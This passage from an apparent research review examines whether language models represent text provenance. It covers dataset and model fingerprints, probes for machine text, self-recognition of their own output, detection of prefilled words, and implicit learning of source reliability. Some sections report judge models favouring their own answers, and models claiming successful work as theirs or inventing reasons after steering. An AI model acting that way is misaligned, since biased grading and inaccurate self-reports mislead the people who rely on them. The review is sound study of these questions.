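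The way people collect and clean a dataset also leaves marks on it. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb are collections of web pages used to train language models, and all three come from the same web crawl and went through similar filters. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) trained a small transformer to identify which collection a text came from. The transformer was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone it reached 87%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63% after studying examples.

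No single cue explains how classifiers tell C4 from FineWeb. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, lists and other layout, accuracy fell from 87% to 72%, and a classifier that used only word counts reached 63%. They also had a language model rewrite both datasets and trained new classifiers on the results. Accuracy ranged from 83% for a close rewrite to 66% when the prompt discouraged special formatting.

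These classifiers learn directly from the text. An ordinary language model might not represent the same differences, but doing so could improve its predictions. Mansour and Heckel trained one model only on C4 and another only on FineWeb, then tested both on new C4 text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 30.5 for the C4 model and 34.2 for the FineWeb model, a difference in loss of about 0.11 nats per token. A model trained on both collections could therefore predict better by identifying which one a text came from. If an experiment takes its human texts from a cleaned web collection and its machine texts straight from a chatbot, a probe might separate them on cleaning alone.

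Differences between models are even larger. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had answered a question. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier trained on answers with the punctuation and formatting removed and the words shuffled was still right 88.9% of the time. Another, trained on only the formatting with all the words blanked out, reached 73.1%. Much of what identifies a chatbot is therefore its word choice and layout.

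Sun and colleagues also ran two experiments that nearly separate style from origin. In one, they trained Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT conversations. A classifier could tell the two models' texts apart 96.5% of the time before this training and 59.8% of the time afterwards, where guessing gives 50%. In the other, they trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, and a classifier told the two copies' texts apart 98.9% of the time. In both experiments, the classifier's success depended on the style a model had learned, and hardly at all on which model was writing.

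Mansour and Heckel found a weaker effect of the same kind. Training Qwen on GPT-4o's answers lowered the accuracy of telling the two apart from 97.4% to 79.8%. The remaining difference could be a trace of the original Qwen or part of GPT-4o's style that Qwen had not yet learned.

### What rewriting removes

Rewriting a passage changes its style but not its original author. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) used summaries of financial risks written by seven language models, as part of a study of whether source information helps in choosing training data. A classifier based on word counts identified the right model for 98.7% of the original passages, and a small transformer did so for 96.0%. Another language model then rewrote the passages in four ways. The table gives the percentage of rewritten passages for which each classifier identified the original model.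 Random guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

| Rewriting | Word counts | Transformer | Character sequences | Character sequences, rewrites in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation and back | 96.7 | 78.7 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| Paraphrase | 53.1 | 54.7 | 51.0 | 99.8 |
| Style of company filings | 29.0 | 9.4 | 49.0 | 99.3 |
| Avoiding detection | 46.9 | 48.9 | 44.7 | 99.6 |

Paraphrasing changed the cues to which model wrote a text, but left enough information to identify it. The first three columns of figures are for classifiers trained only on original passages, and their accuracy collapsed when the text was paraphrased. The last column is for classifiers whose training data included paraphrased passages, and there the one based on character sequences was almost always right.

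This also explains an apparent conflict with Sun and colleagues, whose classifiers still identified the chatbot 91.4% of the time after paraphrasing and 91.8% after translation into Chinese. They trained new classifiers on the rewritten texts. Few of the original words survive translation into Chinese, so these classifiers must have relied largely on what each answer included and how it was organized. Cutting each answer to a one-paragraph summary removed much of that too, and accuracy fell to 58.1%.

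If a probe trained on a model's activations for original texts fails on paraphrases, the direction it learned depended on wording, but the activations may still contain other information about the source. Training a new probe on the paraphrases can test for that information. If the new probe succeeds, some information about the source survived paraphrasing, but the original probe's direction may still have represented style. Experimenters therefore need both results to interpret either one.

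In Armstrong's test of human against machine text, by contrast, the AUROC stayed above 0.9999 under all four kinds of rewriting, even when the rewriting model was told to imitate the human documents. Machine authorship may leave a mark that rewriting by another machine can't remove, but the result could also come from a difference in the task. The machine texts were summaries written to a common prompt, while the human texts were paragraphs cut from companies' annual filings. Armstrong matched them for length and subject, but a paraphrased summary still begins and ends like a summary. Armstrong therefore limits the finding to this set of human texts. The result provides almost no evidence about whether machine origin has a signature of its own.

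### What control tasks can and can't rule out

Researchers often defend a probe with a control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to test whether a probe reads a property from the activations or simply learns the task itself. They first trained a linear probe to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and it was 97.2% accurate. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as a verb, and trained a new probe to predict these tags. It was 71.2% accurate. They call the difference, 26.0 points, the probe's selectivity.

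A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was only 4.5 points. It could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its high score on the real tags was weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar.

This control works less well for whole texts. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the same words appear in training and in testing, so a probe can memorise a word's random tag and use it again. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the task for this reason, since the best model for it only memorises. Whole texts rarely recur, so if an experimenter shuffles the labels "human" and "machine" among them, a probe can memorise the training texts but cannot use those labels to classify new ones. It should score about 0.5 on new texts, however flexible it is. In *Refit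 the Probe* (2026), a similar control shuffles labels among whole sequences of symbols. On a task with two possible answers, the control probes were right between 49.8% and 50.2% of the time, while the real probes were almost always right.

A probe for provenance should pass a shuffled-label test, but so would a probe that had found the wrong property. The punctuation feature with an AUROC of 0.82 would fall to about 0.5 on shuffled labels, because full stops would no longer correlate with the label. That would give it a respectable selectivity of about 0.32. High selectivity shows that the activations contain something that predicts the label, but doesn't identify it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property, which is too strong a claim when another property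 correlates with the target.

A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's original would randomly assign recurring human sources, such as websites or individual writers, to two groups. An experimenter would then train a probe to tell the groups apart and test it on new texts from the same sources. If the probe separated these groups almost as well as it separated human from machine text, its success on machine text would be weak evidence that it had detected anything specific to machines. Mansour and Heckel easily told C4 from FineWeb, which suggests that accuracy on the random groups could be high.

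### A design that would separate the explanations

To separate origin from quality and format, an experimenter needs texts in which the three vary independently. One way is to start with a few hundred sets of facts, each describing an event or a product. For every set, several people and several models would each write good and poor versions in free prose and in a fixed template, giving eight kinds of text with the same content. Graders who don't know who wrote each text would score them all, and the experimenter would keep only the groups in which the human and machine versions scored similarly. The same software would then clean every text so that length, layout and final punctuation matched.

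With this balance, Δq and Δt in the equation are both zero, and the difference in means reduces to **o**. The equation assumes that the effects add up, which may be false, so a useful second test is to train a probe on free human prose and templated machine text, then test it on templated human text and free machine prose. A probe that had learned only about templates would get every comparison backwards, giving an AUROC of 0. A probe that had learned about origin would still score well above 0.5. The same reversal would work for quality. The test texts should also come from writers and models not used in the training texts.

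Matching human and model texts on quality would be the hardest part. Bad human writing has spelling mistakes and drifts off topic, while text from weak models is repetitive and contains made-up facts. Two texts can therefore get the same low grade for different faults, and a probe could learn to detect those faults instead of origin. Good texts are easier to match, so a result that held only for poor texts would be suspect.

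Matching can also only go so far, because a model receives only tokens. If a person and a machine write the same words, the activations are identical and no probe can tell the two apart, so any signal of origin has to rest on some difference in the text. An ideal predictor would use style as a clue to origin, so it isn't a mistake for a model to do the same. The useful question is whether the model combines many clues into one estimate of who wrote the text or represents each clue separately.

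An experimenter could test for a combined estimate by placing the same passage after a line stating that a journalist wrote it or a line stating that a chatbot did. The experimenter would then apply a probe, trained on ordinary human and machine texts without such lines, to the activations within the passage. If the probe's score moved towards "machine" after the chatbot line, the passage's style could not explain the change. The word "chatbot" itself might affect later activations, so the comparison would also need a line that mentions a chatbot as the passage's subject.

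### Which labels does the evidence support?

For now, it is safest to name a direction after the contrast that produced it. Cegin and colleagues found a direction between original and back-translated sentences, which they interpret as "quality". Chi and colleagues found directions that predict graders' scores, so "quality" is a better-supported name for those. "Machine-text direction" is a fair name for what Quaremba and colleagues found, as long as it refers only to the texts the direction separates and doesn't imply that the model represents authorship.

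"Assistant style" is the best-supported single description of what detectors of machine text mostly respond to. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva's detectors, trained on chat models' texts, missed most of the text from models without chat training. Sun and colleagues largely erased the difference between two models by training both on the same chat data, but their classifiers used text, so that result applies to activations only by analogy. None of these experiments rules out a general representation of machine origin alongside the one for style.

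The distinction between origin and style hardly matters for catching chatbot essays, but it matters a good deal for training. A model that learned less from text in an assistant's style would also learn less from people who write that way, and it would treat machine text in any other style as human writing.

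## Do models recognise their own output, and do they treat it differently from human text?

"Self-recognition" can mean that a model's activations differ when it reads its own text, that it answers correctly when asked whether it wrote a text, or that it treats its own text differently without being asked to. Researchers have found some evidence for all three, but a model can show one without the others. A model that tells its own text from human text may only be detecting the style of chatbots, so a test of self-recognition also has to include text from other models.

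### Reading authorship from activations

In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) had four models of one to eight billion parameters summarise BBC news articles in one or two sentences. Each model then read its own summaries and the BBC's. The researchers averaged one layer's activations over all the tokens and fitted a linear classifier to separate the two groups. When the models read the summaries without the articles, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.986 to almost 1.

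For comparison, Ardoin and colleagues tried to separate the model's own summaries from the human ones by perplexity, which should be lower for the model's own text. When the article and the instruction came before the summary, perplexity scored at least 0.97. Without them, it scored between 0.47 and 0.52 for the three Llama models, which is no better than guessing. It scored 0.32 for Ministral, because the human summaries tended to have the lower perplexity. They suspect that Ministral's training data included some of those summaries.

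The context probably matters so much because a text is most predictable to its author in the situation that produced it. If a text comes from a distribution q and a model predicts it with a distribution p, then

average loss = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

Here H(q) is the entropy of the source, the loss that a perfect predictor of q would have. KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using p instead, and it is zero only when p and q match. When a model reads its own summary after the article, p and q are the same, so there is no extra loss. If the article is removed, q still depends on it but p doesn't, so the model has to guess the names and events as any other reader would.

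The activations contain information that perplexity misses, but this experiment can't show that the information is about the model itself. The only other text came from the BBC, so the classifier could be detecting machine text in general or the BBC's house style, even though it worked across news topics. Quaremba and colleagues' probes on Llama-3-8B detected machine text even when other models had written it.

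### Own text against other models' text

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models from different developers answer the same 20 prompts. They ran every model on every set of answers and measured the entropy of its next-token predictions, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one token. All five models had lower entropy on their own answers than on any other model's.

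The pattern held when the researchers told all five models to write as pirates or as scientists, so it doesn't depend on the default assistant style. It varied with model size, from essentially no difference at about two billion parameters to entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on the model's own text at about 70 billion. OLMo-3-32B, an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, showed no effect before chat training. After finetuning on example conversations, the effect appeared only when the text was in the assistant's turn. After further training on preferred and rejected answers, it also appeared elsewhere.

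Surprise seems to be part of the cause. An unexpected token tends to raise the entropy of the model's next prediction, and text by another author should contain more unexpected tokens than the model's own. When G. and Lindsey steered Llama-3.1-70B's activations towards those associated with a surprising token, entropy rose, and when they steered the opposite way, it fell. A model could therefore react to its own text without representing who wrote it. G. and Lindsey call the effect implicit recognition, but "familiarity" describes it equally well. They leave open how a model identifies a text as its own, if it does.

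### Can a model say whether it wrote a text?

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) were the first to trace a model's claims of authorship to a direction in its activations. They began by showing Llama-3-8B-Instruct two summaries of the same article, or two continuations of the same passage, and asking it to pick the one it had written. The model did better than chance at this against human text in all four datasets and against other models' text in three.

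That success came partly from the model using length as a clue, since its own texts were usually longer. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own text from human text, but it largely lost the ability to tell it from other chat models' text. They suggest that chat training makes these models write alike. The rest of their study therefore compares the model's text only with human text, so it can't show whether the model recognises its own writing or chatbot writing in general.

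They also showed the chat model one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. The model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the matching human text in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the dataset. The base model, the version before chat training, stayed at about 50%. Judging by perplexity would often have been more accurate than relying on the chat model's answers, which hardly correlated with perplexity.

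To find the direction, the researchers took 734 pairs of model and human texts that the chat model had classified correctly with high confidence. They asked about authorship again with reworded options labelled A and B, and kept the 290 pairs for which the model got both texts right. They took the difference between the model's mean activations on its own texts and on the human ones, then removed the part that only reflected the choice of answer words, such as "A", "yes" or "me". The most useful vector came from layer 16 of 32, at the last token before the answer.

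Adding this vector to the activations made the model claim authorship of essentially every text, and subtracting it made the model deny authorship just as reliably. When the researchers removed the vector from the activations at the answer, the rate of authorship claims fell from about 50% to under 30%. Removing it had no effect on the base model or on unrelated questions with the same answer format, so the vector doesn't just make the model more likely to agree.

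These results show that the model uses the vector when it answers, but they don't show that it uses the vector to recognise its own text. The fall from 50% to 30% is in how often the model claims to have written a text, regardless of who wrote it, so the model may only have become less willing to claim anything. A vector computed just before the model answers "me" would probably encode that answer anyway.

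In a second experiment, which comes closer to testing recognition, Ackerman and Panickssery added the vector to the tokens of the text itself instead of the answer position, which they call "colouring". The model then tended to claim the coloured text, even when it had to choose between two texts and neither answer meant "me". But removing the vector from the text's tokens did little. In the single-text test, it made the model less confident of the correct answer in 56% of trials on one dataset and 58% on the other, where 50% would mean no effect. The vector can evidently mark a text as the model's own, but the model gets most of its evidence about authorship elsewhere.

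The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or technical. The vector therefore responds to the kind of writing that chat training encourages, whoever produced it. The base model's activations also lay further along the vector for machine-written text than for human text, but this did not affect its answers. Chat training seems to have linked an existing sensitivity to style with the model's representation of itself.

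### Recognising the Assistant

A larger model does much better at the same task, but it seems to recognise a character more than the model that wrote the text. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct about 30 one-sentence summaries each by itself, by humans and by the base model. The model put the probability that it had written a summary at 0.85 to 0.88 for its own and near zero for the human ones, but it was similarly confident that it had written the base model's.

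G. then had the model write summaries as various characters and asked it, in its default role as the Assistant, whether it had written them. The average probability of "me" was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's, although the same weights had produced both. To measure how far each character was from the Assistant, G. compared the model's average activations when told to play that character with its activations in the default role. Across 22 characters, the Assistant tended to claim text less readily when the character was further from it (correlation −0.88).

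Predictability can't fully explain which text the model claims as its own. The model found famous passages, such as lines from Shakespeare, very easy to predict, yet it almost never claimed to have written them. G. proposes that a model playing a distinctive character compares how well that character and the Assistant would each predict the text. This is a likelihood-ratio test, like the one for human and machine sources. The evidence for this proposal is correlational, and G. did not identify the circuits involved.

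The pirate result also shows that different kinds of self-recognition can give very different results. In the entropy experiments, a model playing a pirate had lower entropy when reading its own pirate text than when reading another model's. But a model answering as the Assistant almost always denies writing its pirate text. A training method that relied on a model's own account of what it wrote would therefore miss text it wrote outside the Assistant's style.

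### Replications and failures

Whether models recognise their own text is still contested, as *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues report the main negative result. They collected 100 texts from each of ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, at two lengths, and had every model judge all of them. None of the texts were human-written, so a general sense of how chatbots sound could not help a model identify its own.

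Ten models were asked which of them had written a text. They were right 10.3% of the time at one text length and 10.9% at the other, compared with 10% for guessing. On the longer texts, about 500 words each, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. When asked the simpler question "did you write this?", the models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

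The texts almost certainly contained enough information to identify the model that wrote them, since Sun and colleagues' classifiers could identify the chatbot behind an answer. Some of the failure comes from how the models approach the question. GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea", and in another case that GPT-5 had not been released. A model's training data mostly predates its release, so it contains few descriptions of the model's style. Bai and colleagues' result is strong evidence that these models couldn't report authorship when asked, but we can infer little from it about their activations.

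*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) tested text from many models and found that accuracy depends heavily on the format of the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked their own text about 80% of the time or more on every dataset when it was paired with a text by another author. Most models were close to chance when shown a single text and asked whether it was theirs. Choosing between two texts only requires ranking them, while judging one text also requires a threshold for how familiar it must be to count as the model's own. A model that recognises its own text only weakly could therefore easily pass the first test and fail the second.

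Newer models may be better at naming other authors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, includes models released as late as September 2026. But identifying an author from a sample of their writing is a different task from recognising one's own text without a sample.

### Words put in the model's mouth

Within a conversation, a model could use more than style to decide whether a passage was its own. Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply (a prefill) and let the model continue as if it had written it. If the model had already begun to prepare a different reply, its earlier activations might contain a record of what it was going to write, which it could compare with the prefill.

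Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether several of Anthropic's Claude models could tell their own output from text inserted into their responses. The model read a sentence and had to give the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey prefilled its answer with a random word such as "bread". Asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation and added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations at the original sentence, before the prefilled word. The model then said more often that it had meant to say "bread", and sometimes made up a reason. Adding a vector for an unrelated word, or adding the "bread" vector after the prefilled word, did not have this effect.

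The model's answer therefore depends on its activations from before the word appeared, not just on the words in the conversation. Lindsey interprets this as the model checking an earlier intention. But the added vector may instead have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a sensible reply when the model processed the question. The model could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the vector hadn't overwritten the words, though it may still have changed their meaning. The effect was clearest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable.

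G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked it to "think of a food" and prefilled the reply with "Haggis is". When asked afterwards whether someone had prefilled its answer, the model usually said yes. The researchers then replaced the information that later tokens received from the question with information from a different question, "describe haggis". In four of the five subjects they tested this way, the probability of "prefilled" fell from above 0.5 to below 0.01. The reverse swap made the model say that answers it had generated itself were prefilled.

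They also split the effect of the swap into a part along the directions that track surprise and entropy and a part along all remaining directions. The first part alone changed nothing, while the second reproduced the whole effect. So this model reports a prefill through a separate process from the one that lowers its entropy on its own text, and measuring one gives little information about the other.

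In more natural text, models detect inserted passages inconsistently. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about everyday preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and inserted a passage arguing for the option the model normally rejects. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these passages as not its own, depending on where they were inserted, and never denied writing a passage that was its own. With a more helpful prompt, it identified 95% of passages inserted into its reasoning. In ordinary conversations where the researchers had replaced one of the assistant's turns, the best of 14 models had an AUROC of 0.80. But when the researchers only asked models to continue such conversations, almost none mentioned that anything was wrong.

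Style was a major clue. Claude models detected inserted reasoning much more easily when another model had reworded it, and less easily when they were shown examples that imitated their own answers. Other clues were unrelated to the writing. In one set of transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 pointed to hidden formatting tags that the test software had added by mistake, and several models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded.

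### Do models favour their own answers?

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of others. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that these models favour their own summaries, and that the preference is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own text. This suggested that recognising a text as their own affects how models grade it.

A judge may give its own answers high marks because they are good. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent estimate of each answer's quality from the judge's score. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which deals with medical questions, compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the average rank other judges give it. Both ranks are for the same answer, so differences in quality cancel out.

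Even that leaves a problem, because the questions a model gets wrong are often the ones it can't grade. Suppose that a judge has answered a maths question wrongly and another model has answered it correctly. If the judge votes for its own answer, it may be favouring itself, or it may not know which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two by also showing the judge the same correct answer beside a wrong answer from a third model:

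self-preference = P(vote for its own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

On a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average of 65% of the vote and other models' wrong answers about 42%, so at most about 23 points of the 65% can be due to favouring itself.

Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues conclude that only about 10% of the self-preference they first measured remained after this correction. That figure appears to be a simple mean of the percentage reductions for each model and task, many of which are above 100% because the corrected preference was negative. Several large models still favoured themselves by 10 to 20 points. In the repeat of the 2024 summarisation experiments, however, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less of the vote than they gave other models' inferior summaries.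 This weakens the original evidence that self-recognition leads to self-preference, although the tests were small, with 59 to 173 summaries each, and relied on GPT-5 to decide which summaries were inferior.

Where a model's preference for its own text remains, it might be favouring familiar text without recognising it as its own. G. and Lindsey cite a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges favour text with low perplexity whoever wrote it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. Familiarity would explain those preferences better than strict self-recognition, which would only lead a judge to favour its own text.

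*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) shows that a steering vector can shift a judge model's preference for its own summaries. But the vector comes from the difference between biased and unbiased verdicts, so the result doesn't show whether self-recognition is involved in that preference.

### Labels that name the author

Telling a model who wrote a text has a much clearer effect than leaving it to work this out. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in writing style by having ten models choose story ingredients instead of writing. Each model picked 20 from a fixed list of 200 events, characters, settings and styles, and all ten then graded the selections from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

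Without labels, the models showed no overall preference for their own selections after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. The researchers then added labels, half of them false, to selections that each judge had rated about equally. Selections labelled "your own selection" averaged 4.9, and those labelled "another language model" averaged 4.5. The true source of a selection had almost no effect on its rating.

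Labels can also bias models against machine-generated text in general. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each passage in the same style. People and 13 language models then chose the version that better matched the style. The table gives the percentage who chose GPT-4's version.

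| Labels shown | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 49.4 |
| Correct | 47.8 | 29.8 |
| Swapped | 61.5 | 64.1 |

Swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 points and people's by 13.7. The labels named Queneau and GPT-4, but the models' choices shifted by a similar amount when the labels said only "human-authored" and "AI-authored", so fame probably doesn't explain the gap. In a second study, with 14 models judging one another's versions, the shift was 25.8 points.

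The row without labels is the most relevant to whether models use provenance they infer themselves. The models chose GPT-4's version about half the time, so they showed no sign of penalising unlabelled machine text. They may have failed to detect its origin, or detected it without applying the penalty. GPT-4's versions could also have been better matches, which would hide a small penalty, but probably not one as large as the labels produced.

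Labels don't always shift marks in the same direction. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) finds that their effect depends on the document, and describes a case in which Claude gave a text about chess higher marks when the label named a rival model.

A human label is also not enough to make a model trust a source. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions after telling them how a group of friends, experts or other language models had answered. The group's answer was right half the time, whatever its label. In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers, and the researchers recorded which one the model sided with when it changed its answer. All figures are percentages.

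| Questions | Gave the same wrong answer as nine experts | Gave the same wrong answer as nine language models | Changed towards an expert, against a language model | Changed towards a friend, against a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5 | 16.0 | 91.2 | 39.8 |
| Reasoning | 39.0 | 15.5 | 94.7 | 37.9 |
| Moral judgement | 63.9 | 38.7 | 81.3 | 27.9 |

The models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong with no advice, so nine language models giving the wrong answer had only a small influence, while nine experts had a large one. For Llama-3.3-70B, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how far the advice moved the log odds of the answer. When the advice on reading questions was wrong, the average shift was equivalent to multiplying the odds of the wrong answer by about 2,900 for nine experts, 40 for nine language models and 10 for nine friends.

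Human friends had no more influence than other language models, and less when friends and language models disagreed. The models were therefore responding to expertise, not to whether the source was human. Bajaj and Tiganj did not include language models described as experts, so their results can't show whether these would have been as persuasive as human experts.

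## Can a model learn to trust some sources more than others during training?

In finetuning experiments, ordinary training can cause a language model to learn more from later text that carries the mark of a reliable source. Researchers call this implicit meta-learning because the model learns how much to learn from a text, although the training procedure isn't designed to teach it that. Experiments with labels in a prompt can't demonstrate this effect, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

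The main demonstration comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They gave famous people random aliases and finetuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages on facts about those people.

### The experiment step by step

The dataset covered 4,000 people, with six questions about each, such as when they were born and what they did. Suppose Cleopatra's alias is "xyz". The model trains on questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do? Queen", and separately on a definition linking the alias to the name, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here "qwerty" is a tag, a random six-character string that stands for a source. A second tag, say "mvbkte", appears in false definitions. For example, "mvbkte abc Socrates" is false because the answers to the questions about "abc"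 don't fit Socrates. In stage one, about 1,000 people had a true definition with the first tag, and another 1,000 had a false definition with the second.

Definitions and questions were separate documents, so the model could connect them only through its weights. If it learned that "xyz" was Cleopatra, it could use what it already knew about her to predict the answers. Text with the first tag therefore helped the model predict other documents, and text with the second tag didn't. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with new random tags and aliases, so any consistent difference between the tags had to come from stage one.

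In stage two, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, about 320 for each tag. A definition might read "qwerty bgn Darwin" or "mvbkte qwe Curie". This stage included no questions about the new aliases, so learning more from one tag than from the other could not lower the loss. The researchers then asked the model about these aliases and counted the answers that were true of the person named in the definition. The model did better on aliases defined with the reliable tag, and the researchers call the differences "small but significant". When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model got fewer answers right overall, but the gap between the tags was larger.

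The training loss on the definitions was almost the same for both tags, so the model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well. But the tags affected how much a definition changed the model's answers to questions about the alias.

### How robust is the effect?

The effect depended on how well the tag had predicted the truth in stage one. When half of each tag's definitions were true, the tags made no difference. When 95% of the first tag's definitions were true and 95% of the second tag's were false, the model learned more from the first tag's false definitions than from the second tag's true ones. This happened even though the model had also trained on questions whose answers contradicted those false definitions.

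The effect was stronger in larger models, and in the Pythia family it first became noticeable at one billion parameters. Size may matter partly because the experiment relies on the model already knowing the facts about each person. The effect also appeared in Llama-2-7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count T5-3B, which has a different architecture, as another replication, but their detailed results for it are weak. With two-stage training, the effect appeared on the questions about people but not on a second dataset about films and books.

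The effect also depended on word order, and was reliable only when the person's name came last in the definition, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". When the alias came last, the model mostly failed to answer questions about it. This fits the "reversal curse", the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

Two further experiments suggest that the effect doesn't require a pretrained language model. A small transformer trained from scratch on aliases for the numbers 0 to 99 showed a weak but statistically clear effect across 50 runs, and an image classifier trained on grids of handwritten digits also showed the effect. When the researchers gave the transformer more questions about each alias in stage one, it answered nearly all the test questions correctly and the definitions stopped making a difference.

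Stage two also introduced a third tag that the model had not seen before. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on aliases defined with this new tag than on those defined with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and the order reversed when they trained on the data from both stages together. On that test, stage one had evidently reduced learning from the unreliable tag, but there is no sign that it had raised learning from the reliable tag above the level for an unfamiliar source.

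### Gradient alignment

One proposed mechanism concerns gradients. The gradient of a document's loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. For plain gradient descent, a step on a definition changes the loss on a related question by approximately

change in question loss ≈ −η × (**g**_definition · **g**_question)

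Here η is the step size and the dot is the inner product of the two gradients, which is larger when they are longer and more closely aligned. If stage one makes the gradients of reliable definitions align more closely with those of their questions, a later step on a reliable definition will also improve the model's answers to the matching questions.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this after stage one, using stage-two definitions and questions that the model had not yet trained on. Gradients for definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with the gradients for their questions, by both inner product and cosine similarity. But this result comes close to restating the effect, because if a definition teaches the model more about a question, their gradients must, to a first approximation, have a larger inner product. A full explanation also has to include why stage one produces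 the alignment.

The researchers point to a theory by Smith and colleagues (2021) as a possible explanation for implicit meta-learning. According to the theory, training on small random batches favours weights where the gradients of different examples vary little, and this tendency weakens as batches grow. In the experiments, implicit meta-learning also weakened with larger batches, and it effectively disappeared when each batch contained essentially the whole dataset. But the model's overall performance fell too, so the effect could have weakened for another reason.

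A third measure, the squared distance between gradients, is closest to what the theory describes, but it did not support the theory on the stage-two data, where the distances were similar for the two tags or larger for the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute this to the longer gradients of reliable definitions, which is plausible because longer gradients can be farther apart even when they are better aligned. For example, two gradients of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.2 have a squared distance of 1.6, while two of length 2 with a similarity of 0.5 have a squared distance of 4. Still, the evidence for alignment is much stronger than the evidence that small-batch training causes it.

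### Selective retrieval

Under the other proposed mechanism, the model learns equally from both sources but makes less use of what it learned from the unreliable one when it answers questions. During stage one, it might store both kinds of definition but learn to retrieve only the reliable ones. In stage two, it would store each new definition in a similar place to earlier ones with the same tag, so it would again retrieve only the reliable ones.

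To test this, the researchers gave the model questions about aliases and trained linear probes on its activations to predict which tag each alias's definition had carried. If the model used the tag to decide what to retrieve, the probes should be able to read the tag from those activations. For definitions in the usual order of tag, alias and name, the probes did no better than guessing. They couldn't even tell whether an alias had been defined. When the alias came before the tag, the probes succeeded. Implicit meta-learning occurred with both orders, so it doesn't seem to need a readable record of the tag. In a July 2024 summary, Krasheninnikov calls the selective retrieval hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated".

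A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so the failure doesn't rule out retrieval. But it suggests that a source can change what a model learns from a document without being readable later, when the model uses the fact it learned.

A simpler account is that the model learned to read the tags as "is" and "isn't". Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried those words as tags, without stage one. The model showed more learning from the "is" statements than from the "isn't" statements on questions about who an alias was, but not on questions about facts such as the person's country. In a related interpretation, *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) treats a source's reliability as a hypothesis that the model infers because it explains the other training data. Both accounts describe what the model may have inferred about the tags, but not how that inference changes later updates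 to the weights.

### Does a model record when it learned something?

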